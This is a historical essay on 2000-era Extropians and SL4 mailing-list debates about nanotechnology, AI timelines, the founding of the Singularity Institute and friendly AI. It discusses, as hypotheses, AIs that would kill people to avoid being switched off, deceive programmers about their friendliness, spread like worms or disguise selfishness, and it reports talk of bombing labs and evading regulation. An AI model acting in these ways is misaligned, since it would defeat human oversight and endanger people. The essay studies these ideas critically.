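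He also thought weapons would come early. Automated production of plain diamond would be enough for military superiority in fighter jets, and mass-produced nuclear bombs would follow soon after. He worried too that governments would classify nanocomputers as military equipment and keep them from AI researchers, "and specifically the Singularity Institute". He wanted a "brute-force" AI program, relying on raw computing power, to be ready when the new hardware arrived. Fabulich had assumed that AI would make nanotechnology possible, but Yudkowsky saw that nanotechnology might also make AI possible, which would give a great advantage to whoever controlled the first nanocomputers.

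Bradbury agreed about the slow start but blamed a shortage of people and designs. If Zyvex's founder was right that assembly in diamond would work by 2010, the engineers needed for it were just starting high school, and hardly any of them were planning such a career. Eight years after Drexler's technical book *Nanosystems*, nobody had produced a nanocomputer design that specified every atom. Bradbury also rejected the price of $1 million a gram, because buyers could get the same computing power from many ordinary machines and would not pay much more for a tiny one.

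Bradbury was equally unimpressed by the jets. He argued that diamond missiles could shoot down diamond aircraft, and that a country making bombs would still have to get uranium past inspectors and satellites. The missile argument works only if the defender has nanotechnology too. Bradbury thought this likely because he estimated that other countries were two to ten years behind the United States, but that lag would do little to reassure anyone who feared an American first strike, or a nuclear attack by a rival that expected one.

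### Hanson's factories and Clark's Santa Claus

Hanson thought that even complete success would change the economy less than people on the list imagined. He had done the calculation the day before he answered Fabulich, in a discussion of whether the first company with an assembler would dominate the world, and had treated nanotechnology as better factory equipment. Manufacturing was about 17 per cent of the American economy, and equipment and other physical capital earned perhaps 20 per cent of income, so factory equipment earned 17 per cent of 20 per cent, or roughly 3.5 per cent. He told Fabulich that making all of it free would be worth about one ordinary year of economic growth. Cheaper human labour in every industry, which AI or uploading might provide, would be "a huge deal".

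John Clark objected that Hanson had counted too little. He argued that farming is just another kind of manufacturing for a machine that handles atoms, and that people would not need most transport if they could make things on the spot, or plumbers and mechanics if they could replace whatever broke. Hanson replied that Clark's "Nanotechnology", with a capital N, apparently cooked dinner, gave haircuts and built dams, whereas his own "nanotech" was "just atomic-precision factories", which people would have to learn how to use. He added that if Santa was giving things out, they might as well ask for the better one.

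The next day Hanson granted that his factory could make most of its own parts, including simple computers and machine tools. Clark thought this was enough to change the world for ever, but Hanson still denied that it would amount to "magic Santas". His 3.5 per cent is best read as a minimum, because it measures the saving on goods that factories already make and leaves out new ones, such as cell-repair machines. But it shows how much work remains outside the factory.

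Hanson gave the example of a bridge. He doubted that anyone could take a design, throw "nanodust" at it and say, "Build it for me over there." Chris Hibbert, another subscriber, explained why. Someone would still have to work out where the road should connect, how deep to sink the supports, how to allow for local winds and traffic, and how deep and wide to leave the channel for ships.

Clark thought that the bridge gave a misleading idea of work with atoms. On 13 July Clark repeated six reasons, which he had first listed about five years earlier, why an assembler would need far less intelligence than a worker on a production line:

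- Atoms are cheap, while manufactured parts are expensive.
- A factory uses thousands or millions of kinds of part. Nature offers 92 elements, and about 20 of them make up almost everything.
- Each manufactured part breaks in its own way, but nothing an assembler does can damage an atom.
- Two hydrogen atoms are exactly alike, so an assembler can treat them alike. No two car doors are.
- A rod can be 27 or 28 carbon atoms long but never 27.56, so there are no small errors of measurement to correct.
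- Atoms join in only a few ways, like Lego bricks, whereas a windscreen and its frame take great skill to fit together.

Fabulich went through the list the same night. He wrote that Drexler's own designs used struts, bearings and rivets, each made of many atoms, rather than working atom by atom. Grouping atoms into parts made the calculations manageable, but such parts could break. Steel beams were cheap and nearly identical, yet robots still did not put up buildings with them. He also thought organic chemistry was much more complicated than Lego.

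In his answer, Clark described a car factory, where workers spend most of their time banging and shoving parts that don't quite fit. He argued that if the parts had been identical, engineers could have recorded a robot's movements once and replayed them for every car, and factories would have been fully automatic in the 1950s. An embryo grows without intelligence guiding it because its DNA is a recipe that works with identical parts.

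The embryo is Clark's best example, but it also supports Fabulich's side. Building an embryo takes no intelligence because the recipe evolved over an immense time, as Fabulich had already hinted. Clark admitted that designing a complex machine without AI would stay as difficult as it was in 2000. Finney, who said he had never built anything more complex than a dog house, also thought that perfect parts would let machines assemble things by rote. Hanson thought such arguments showed only that engineers can sometimes reduce the intelligence needed for assembly by putting more into the design or by controlling the conditions more closely. Nobody knew how far they could take this, or whether it would be cheaper.

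Finney also recalled a bet that would have tested part of the question at ordinary scale, and Lorrey quoted it in his reply. In 1995 the computer scientist Nick Szabo had bet $100 that nobody would get machines to assemble over 10,000 kilograms of near-copies of themselves within 60 days at any time in the next ten years. The machines would start with piles of separate parts and a combined weight of less than 100 kilograms, not counting the parts, so their mass would have to double about every nine days. Lorrey thought that a desktop computer and a small computer-controlled lathe could already reproduce everything in the pair except the chips, without which the copies would not run.

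### Weak links in the race argument

The assumption that uploading requires nanotechnology is the easiest to dispute. Hanson said that this depended on how much detail about neurons and synapses a copy would need. A company could spend billions of dollars scanning a single brain because it could make money from every copy. Scientists had read the human genome without advanced nanotechnology because one reading was likewise worth the expense. If he was right, uploading could come before both nanotechnology and AI.

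Fabulich was also vague about what sort of AI nanotechnology requires. Bradbury (2000), in *No AI for Nano/No Nano for copyloads*, wrote that "you do *not* need classical AI". Engineers would need "matter compilers", programs that translate a design into steps for an assembler, along with tools for checking designs and a large library of molecular parts. He noted that people stop calling something AI once programmers know how to do it, as they had with chess. If such tools are enough, nanotechnology depends on better software, and its makers could develop it without a seed AI that might kill them.

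The comparison with a building site is also doubtful. Builders can hire people who know how to deal with awkward parts, so they have less reason to automate everything. In 2000 chip factories were making processors with tens of millions of transistors, without workers placing any of them by hand. A chip factory resembles an assembler more closely than a crane does, because it works from a finished design in tightly controlled conditions. But the chips still required years of human design work, which supports Fabulich's prediction of slow progress.

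Grey goo is a harder problem for Fabulich's argument. A replicator only has to copy itself to cause a disaster, not build a skyscraper or a rocket engine, and bacteria copy themselves without any intelligence. Someone would have to design the replicator first, and Brown's comparison with the space shuttle suggests how hard that might be, but one successful design would be enough. Nanotechnology could therefore become deadly long before it became as useful as Clark hoped, and Fabulich's argument gives no reason to expect AI to arrive before that danger.

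Fabulich's subject line included a more modest version of his claim, "Nanotech w/out AI will be slow", which his evidence supports much better. But slow nanotechnology would arrive after AI only if AI developed quickly, and he took from Yudkowsky the assumption that seed AI might be coming soon.

By 2026 AI has come first, and the assembler still exists only on paper and in simulations. Drexler (2024), in *AI has unblocked progress toward advanced nanotechnology*, credited AI with clearing the route he had proposed in 1981. Engineers would design proteins, use them to build molecular machines that bring reactive molecules together precisely, and use those machines to make better ones. The difficulty of designing proteins held this up for forty years, until programs such as AlphaFold, which predicts proteins' shapes, made it much easier. Several more generations of materials and devices have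 to follow, and Drexler expects design to be the bottleneck again and AI to set the pace.

This is close to what Fabulich predicted, but it also supports Bradbury, because AlphaFold is a specialised tool and not a seed AI. Drexler's account contradicts Clark, who wrote in 2000 that nanotechnology "all comes down to picking up an atom here and putting it over there". Drexler said that chemistry doesn't work that way, and that fantasies about tiny fingers moving single atoms had caused a pointless controversy. Clark forwarded the article to an Extropian discussion group the next day. In the web version, *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, Drexler uses "generative" to distinguish his original idea from the research on new materials that took over its name.

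### From the plan to the institute

Yudkowsky published a plan for building AI before the list had agreed on whether nanotechnology or AI would come first. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, he told a smaller mailing list about *The Plan to Singularity* in September 1999 and posted the first full version to the Extropians on 1 January 2000. In it, he argued that a mind was too complex for any single project to build with the money it was likely to raise, so he wanted to publish the core of the AI as open-source software, which anyone could read and improve, like the Linux operating system. He hoped to attract programmers because, he wrote, every true hacker "wants to code an AI and save the world".

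He did not intend to rely on that. The first product would be a modest AI that helped people find errors in their programs. By his figures, information technology accounted for half of American capital spending, so companies would pay for anything that made software cheaper to write. An industry would grow around the AI and improve it. A non-profit institute would pay for the first prototype and eventually for running the final program on rented supercomputers. He expected the institute to start with one or two full-time developers and hoped that Silicon Valley millionaires would support it later.

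The plan also covered opposition from governments. Yudkowsky wanted his supporters to fight attempts at AI regulation, or "evade those regulations if they are successful". If necessary, the project could move to Australia or China. He had already dropped an earlier idea of running the final program across the internet, partly because it would have been too tempting a target for regulators and protesters.

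On 18 May Yudkowsky (2000), in *SITE*, announced *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a*, a new version of his 1998 design for a seed AI. "The theory of general intelligence has arrived," he told the list, and he asked readers to spread the word. He had rushed it out for a Foresight Institute gathering. The new theory led him to think that a seed AI might need far fewer resources than he had thought, so he dropped the open-source project and the new industry in favour of a private research team. On 1 September he marked large parts of the January plan obsolete, but kept it as a fallback in case seed AI proved harder than he now expected.

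By then Yudkowsky had founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Georgia with Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur he had met on the Extropians list, and Sabine Atkins, then Sabine Stoeckel. *Yudkowsky* (2005), a blogger's copy of the Wikipedia article on the institute, gives the date as 22 July 2000 and leaves out Sabine Atkins. The institute's own website, as quoted in Timelines, names all three founders and gives the date of incorporation as 27 July. Its tax return for 2000 gives only the month. The later date has the better source, but the name was already in use on 12 July, when Yudkowsky mentioned the institute and gave its web address in a message to Fabulich's thread.

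The institute's tax return gave its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". In April 2001, Yudkowsky wrote in *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status* that the institute meant to "directly implement the Singularity" by designing, developing and teaching the seed AI that would become the first transhuman AI.

Vita-More, unsure what the new organisation was for, asked whether it would research the coming Singularity and how to deal with the growth of machine intelligence, or "exercise a belief system". "Neither," Yudkowsky answered, in a message that Brian Atkins quoted on 3 September. "We're here to build the superintelligence." Yudkowsky added that their analysis had shown this course to be significantly more promising than any other, and that time was valuable. Atkins referred her to another futurist, John Smart, for conferences and publicity. Yudkowsky's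 certainty is hard to reconcile with his having replaced most of his strategy within eight months that year.

According to Timelines, Yudkowsky realised between 2000 and 2003 that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. The institute, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, later concentrated on the mathematics of making AI safe. In 2023 Yudkowsky, who had once thought it useless even to try to slow nanotechnology, called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large AI training runs. The following year MIRI set out to persuade the major powers to halt development of the most advanced AI.

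## The autumn dispute over friendly AI, and the SL4 list

By the first week of September 2000, when the Singularity Institute was about six weeks old, a thread congratulating Yudkowsky and Brian Atkins had turned into an argument about the AI they wanted to build. Zero Powers understood why people would want a friendly AI but could not see what reason it would have to be friendly. He said that in its place he would think humans unworthy of his attention, and would feel exploited if they kept bringing him their "puny, little problems" when he could be out exploring.

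Yudkowsky replied on 5 September that Zero Powers would feel this way because he was an evolved human, whose ancestors did better if they noticed cheats and resented exploitation. A designed mind has no such ancestors, so it would not resent anything unless someone built resentment into it. Another subscriber, who signed as xgl, made the same argument about self-interest and doubted that a superintelligence would be especially attached to itself, since "all that matters is the goal".

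### Supergoals and subgoals

Yudkowsky's case depended on the distinction between supergoals and subgoals, which he thought the list kept ignoring. A supergoal is something a mind wants for its own sake, while a subgoal is something it wants only because it serves a supergoal. For example, someone taking a train only to visit a friend has no reason to catch it if the friend cancels.

Yudkowsky used this to answer Zero Powers, who thought that nobody could build a superintelligence without curiosity, and that a curious one would find better things to do than grant wishes. He replied that it would seek knowledge in order to grant wishes better. It would need goals and a model of the world, but would not need to enjoy anything. A month later Zero Powers pointed out that knowledge would make an unfriendly AI more efficient too. Zero Powers was right, because knowledge helps with almost any supergoal,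 so an AI's curiosity is no evidence of what its supergoal is.

On 7 September Jon Reeves, who usually only read the list, asked why an AI would go to the trouble of exterminating several billion people. Yudkowsky agreed that it would have no motive to, but said the danger was that it would see no particular difference between people and other matter, and would "use us for spare parts". Reeves also expected it to value diversity, as he thought most intelligent beings do. Yudkowsky asked how that goal would get into "an arbitrary piece of source code". Friendliness, he said, would be in the AI's code "because the programming team put it there". On this view, Reeves and Zero Powers had both mistakenly assumed that an AI would have human traits, goodwill in Reeves's case and pride in Zero Powers's.

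Yudkowsky said that the programmers had to succeed the first time, by designing an AI that could be trusted to recover from their errors. If it wasn't clever enough to rewrite itself safely, it should realise this and help them add safeguards. Zero Powers called this "a very thin line of 'what-ifs'". He added that friendship is as much a product of evolution as enmity, and doubted that anyone could engineer one without suggesting the other. Yudkowsky denied that he was counting on the AI to return anyone's friendship. He said that builders had to be friendly towards it so that they would tell it the truth, which it needed to become a coherent mind.

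This answers the charge of inconsistency but not the worry about errors. An AI can recognise a mistake in its code by asking whether the code serves its supergoal, but if the programmers have written down the wrong supergoal, it has nothing to check that against. In another September thread Yudkowsky suggested a "Friendliness Seeker", an AI that starts somewhere in "Friendly Space" and tries to stay there however much its design changes. Matt Gingell, a subscriber, compared the idea to a blotch of white paint with grey edges, in which an AI that starts near the middle need not know exactly where the white ends. But he objected that someone would have to ground the notion of Friendly Space in something, or the AI could not tell whether it had left.

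Zero Powers found a larger problem when he asked what would keep the AI to its supergoal once it started to ask why it existed. Yudkowsky replied that if there is no objective morality, the question has no answer and the AI has no reason to change. If there is one, "then the initial suggestions will get junked anyway". Zero Powers took this as a concession that there was little assurance of a human-friendly AI. He had read the reply correctly, though his own reason for doubt, that the machine would scorn "ignoramus humans", was weak. Yudkowsky was promising an AI that would keep its makers' goal unless it discovered a better one, and he was calm about that possibility only because he assumed that whatever it discovered would be good.

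### Leitl's mutants

Leitl expected selection to shape AIs whatever their makers intended. He wrote on 27 September that the first AI to take hold in the network would spread like a worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine), leaving mutated copies everywhere. Copying is much faster than adding hardware, so the copies would run short of machines at once. If each took a minute to make another, a single program would fill a million computers in twenty minutes. After that, copies could multiply only by replacing other copies, and the less fit would be deleted.

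Earlier that day Yudkowsky had asked him which supergoal would make an AI diversify like this. Yudkowsky argued that diversifying would not help the AI to be friendly, to survive or to be happy. He thought it plausible only for a mind with an explicit drive to reproduce at the expense of its own welfare.

Selection doesn't need a motive, however, and bacteria diversify without one. It does need copies that differ in ways they pass on. Unlike bacteria, software can avoid such differences, because a computer can copy a program exactly and check the result. An AI with a goal has good reason to check, since a mutant might work against it. Leitl's argument is therefore strong for AIs bred by evolutionary methods, or for many AIs competing for the same machines, but much weaker for a single AI that controls its own copying.

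Leitl came close to granting this in his message of 4 October, when he said that the institute was not a considerable threat because it had little money and had sworn off evolutionary algorithms. He was more afraid of military research, of people who might write evolving worms, and of Hugo de Garis, a researcher who hoped to evolve artificial brains. But he warned Brian Atkins that evolution might return indirectly once code was rewriting code, and asked him to keep the program offline.

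### Bombing the laboratory

By the end of September Leitl was ready to use force. He said he would "literally nuke individual facilities" if the threat was convincing, and he compared himself to the Peacers, who suppress dangerous technology in one of Vinge's novels. Two days earlier he had advised against attacking an AI that was already loose, because isolated "pinpricks" would only annoy it. The two positions are consistent, since destroying a laboratory could stop an AI only before it escaped.

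Yudkowsky (2000), in *Eugene's nuclear threat*, asked whether Leitl was sure he would know better than people who had built an AI and worked hard on its friendliness. He expected one group to create one mind, which would then create the Singularity. He argued that voting and laws make sense where people have to go on living together, but that this was a single engineering decision and the best course was to trust the engineer. He named people he would trust, including Drexler and Fabulich. Less than an hour later he added that good intentions were not enough without competence, and that he was not "screamingly enthusiastic" about the competence of whoever came first. But he wrote, "We are all free-enterprisers here, I hope", and argued that coercion would only make things worse.

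Trust is a poor basis for a decision that nobody can repeat. People learn which bridge-builders to trust because some bridges fall down, but in Yudkowsky's scenario nobody could learn from a failure. A team might also finish first because it skipped the precautions. Yudkowsky promised to trust any successful team that showed "a basic concern with Friendly AI", but did not explain what to do about a team that showed none.

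Leitl replied that if he was wrong, some researchers would be dead, whereas if they were wrong, everyone would be, perhaps across millions of light years. If a raid kills a hundred researchers and six billion lives are at stake, it saves lives on average as long as it lowers the chance of extinction by more than one in sixty million. Almost any suspicion would meet that standard, including a suspicion that the bombers themselves might cause extinction.

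On 1 October, Yudkowsky argued that stopping the AI might itself kill everyone, because grey goo might come instead. He also argued that a rule allowing Leitl to kill AI researchers would allow opponents of genetically modified crops to bomb Monsanto, and would allow Yudkowsky to kill Leitl "this instant", since Leitl might slow AI down in favour of nanotechnology. He asked whether a world that handled new technologies this way would really get better results than a non-violent one.

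Finney examined the threat itself. To get from someone breeding an AI by evolutionary methods to the end of the world, he wrote in a message that Samantha Atkins quoted on 2 October, Leitl had to assume all of the following:

- The method produces an AI at all.
- The AI hits no bottleneck as it improves itself.
- It wants to wipe out humans.
- It succeeds.
- This is a bad thing.

If each of the first four assumptions had a 50 per cent chance of being true, the chance of all four would be about 6 per cent. That is a good reason to doubt that any particular laboratory is a convincing threat, but it is still far more than one in sixty million, so Finney's list of assumptions cannot refute Leitl's arithmetic without Yudkowsky's argument about rules. Finney's third assumption is also stronger than Leitl needed, because his argument would also work with an AI that wanted people only for spare parts.

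Finney's last assumption came from his view, already familiar to the list, that a curious and exploratory successor might be worth having. He added that people justify destroying less intelligent creatures every time they eat. Samantha Atkins replied that some people are vegans for that reason, and that humans are themselves an expanding, curious and exploratory form of life. She thought that ending humanity instead of transforming it was "as bad as it gets", and asked what standard of good anyone could apply from entirely outside humanity. Finney had said only that the outcome might not be "entirely evil", but he still needed a standard to support that weaker claim.

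Brian Atkins thought the argument was pointless because there were no "Turing Police" to stop anyone building an AI. Leitl answered, "Perhaps there should be one," in a reply that Atkins quoted on 2 October. Leitl said following the logic of the debate had led him to a position he would once not have dreamed of holding. His position now resembled Joy's relinquishment, at least for AI. He had no plans to campaign for it, because he was no good at politics and did not expect the threat to matter for two or three decades.

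Yudkowsky has since moved much closer to Leitl's position. In 2023 he wanted governments to ban large training runs and enforce the ban by bombing a rogue data centre if necessary. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), his book with Nate Soares, also calls for an international ban that states would back with force. This is consistent with his argument of 1 October, because a treaty between states doesn't entitle every researcher to kill his rivals. But he has given up his argument of 29 September that the world should trust the engineers and keep politics out of it.

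### Minsky and the Goldbach Conjecture

That October, Brian Atkins offered the list some evidence that other people were thinking about friendly AI. One was Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, who had attended Yudkowsky's talk on the subject at a Foresight gathering. On 24 October, Yudkowsky recalled Minsky saying roughly that an AI asked to solve the Goldbach Conjecture (that every even number above two is the sum of two primes) might wipe everyone out to stop them from interfering. Yudkowsky described Minsky as "Still at the subgoal-stomping-on-a-supergoal stage" and dismissed him "unless something new pops up".

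In the AI that Yudkowsky had in mind, proving the conjecture would be a subgoal of helping the people who had asked for the proof, so killing them to get it would defeat the purpose. But this reply assumes that the builders have already given the AI the right supergoal. If the proof is itself the supergoal, nothing in the AI's goals counts against killing the mathematicians. It would have a reason to kill them once it worked out that it cannot finish the proof if someone switches it off, even if it didn't hate them or care about its own survival for its own sake.

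This is now a standard argument, known as instrumental convergence. Econlib (2016) published a version about an AI whose goal is to make paperclips. The AI doesn't hate you, but "you're made out of atoms" that it could use, so leaving you alive would mean fewer paperclips. It also has reason to gain resources, improve itself and persuade its programmers that it is friendly. Yudkowsky had made much the same point about spare parts seven weeks before he dismissed Minsky. In Minsky's example, people might be obstacles as well as raw material.

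In December 2004 Yudkowsky admitted that he had once been badly mistaken about "the inevitable benevolence of SIs" (superintelligences). He partly blamed the people who had kept telling him that intelligence has nothing to do with morality. He thought this was false of humans, and in defending himself against it he had come to believe something false about AIs. He didn't say when he had held the mistaken view, but his messages of September 2000 suggest that he had partly abandoned it by then. He no longer expected kindness from arbitrary code, but he still trusted a superintelligence to replace its makers' goals with something better.

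By 2004 Yudkowsky thought that a friendly AI was harder to build than one that merely improved itself, and that someone had to build the friendly one first. In a reply to Justin Corwin, who wanted a way to tell investors what AI was likely to do for them, he interrupted Corwin's sentence after "do" and wrote, "Turn the solar system into paperclips." He added that doing something "for us" "takes a little more work".

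### A smaller list

That exchange took place on SL4, a smaller list whose first message is dated 6 February 2000. This was five weeks before Joy's essay reached the Extropians and more than five months before the institute existed, so neither was the reason for starting the list.

People had been complaining about the Extropians list for some time. In April 1999 Yudkowsky (1999), in *LIST*, announced a restricted list for Singularitarians, people who wanted to bring about the Singularity as fast as possible. Its charter complained that the Extropians discussed too little that was practical, that nobody talking had the resources to do anything, and that there were too many poor messages. Yudkowsky would approve every member himself. He wanted internet tycoons, AI researchers and science-fiction authors, and was willing to relax the standard of dedication for "any random millionaire". Anyone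 who could not spell, reason or keep to the topic would get a "gentle referral to the Extropian mailing list".

The charter also left most discussion of philosophy, ethics and morality to the Extropians list, along with the question of whether a future was desirable in principle. Samantha Atkins's quarrel with Finney would have been off-topic on SL4.

More, the president of Extropy Institute, was also unhappy with the main list. In June 1999 he suggested shutting it down while the institute reconsidered its purpose, because it lacked the quality and civility he wanted. He proposed a free-for-all list under another name, and then a set of lists on particular topics, possibly including one for AI. A focused list was therefore consistent with what he had proposed.

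Julian Assange, a programmer who later founded WikiLeaks, asked the Extropians on 5 February 2000, the day before SL4's first message, whether their list had a moderated or filtered version (Assange, 2000). He wanted one without the paranoiacs, the Area 51 enthusiasts and the "diy guides to sex organ modification". His complaint was about noise rather than a lack of AI discussion, so only the timing suggests a link to SL4.

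SL4 did not immediately become the place for serious argument. On 12 March a subscriber named Patrick posted a *Washington Post* story about Joy's essay, a day before Smith brought the essay to the Extropians. Three weeks later Greg A, the head of a software company, replied that his firm's technology could help keep humanity in control. In June turbocrazed (2000) posted, without comment, a news report about a chip that imitated some of the brain's wiring. A few messages can't show how busy the list was, but the Extropians had discussed Joy's essay far more thoroughly.

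On 1 October someone on SL4 asked Ben Goertzel, whose company was building an AI called Webmind, whether he was worried about runaway AI. Goertzel replied that he had no "big" concerns about machines turning evil for reasons of their own, because AIs on the internet would grow up serving people instead of fighting predators. He worried more about evil humans using them. He attached part of a forthcoming book, which said that a programmer could give a Webmind compassion by making its happiness rise when others were happy.

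The excerpt is less cheerful than the message. Goertzel saw that one selfish Webmind in a compassionate society would have an advantage, and that others would copy it until the society dissolved. A global authority could not prevent this, because nobody owned the internet. The only remedy he could see was for compassionate Webminds to shun selfish ones, which would then learn to disguise themselves. He had independently come close to Leitl's conclusion, though he still had an intuition that things would turn out well.

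Brian Atkins forwarded all of this from SL4 to the larger Extropians list the next day, expecting it to give Leitl "severe indigestion". Leitl, its most determined critic, objected to it almost line by line. His fear was the reverse of Goertzel's, because "You can't use a god". System administrators would hunt programs loose on the internet, he argued, which would select for stealth and cunning. He wanted "cold, hard numbers" instead of intuition.

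Serious discussions of AI seem to have continued on the Extropians list during those weeks, and Yudkowsky wrote repeatedly in the threads on friendliness and on Leitl's threat. But he was losing patience, and on 24 September he complained that after weeks of explanation nobody was "even bothering to distinguish between subgoals and supergoals". Samantha Atkins warned him that he would need enough public understanding to avoid being lynched or shut down. He answered that he needed only a small number of people, most of whom would understand at the first attempt, and a small list suited that view. By late October he and Goertzel had traded comments about friendly AI on SL4, and were putting off a fuller discussion until each had read more of the other's work. Goertzel pictured an AI that grew cleverer slowly within a human economy, and Yudkowsky hoped to persuade him at least to design for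 something much faster.

In November the dispute over vetting new subscribers gave people another reason to leave. In More's view, two or three people were "wildly overreacting". In *Approval Procedure*, Assange (2000) argued that the only use for newcomers' personal details was retribution, and told More to "Just moderate the list." He had given up on the full list long before and was reading a version that another subscriber filtered, which gave him what he had asked for in February without leaving for SL4.

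The clearest sign of a move to SL4 came on 19 April 2001, when a subscriber called Arctic Fox replied to a message on the Extropians list about publishing a seed AI's code. Arctic Fox pointed the message's writer to SL4's archive, where others had recently been discussing open-source seed AI and how the institute should handle the press.

In February 2002, Yudkowsky invited the Extropians to SL4's first live chat, for which Extropy Institute had lent its server. In the invitation, *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST* (Yudkowsky 2002), he told them that SL4 was a "topic focus" list, not a "free speech" one, and preferred advanced topics to "rehashing the basics".
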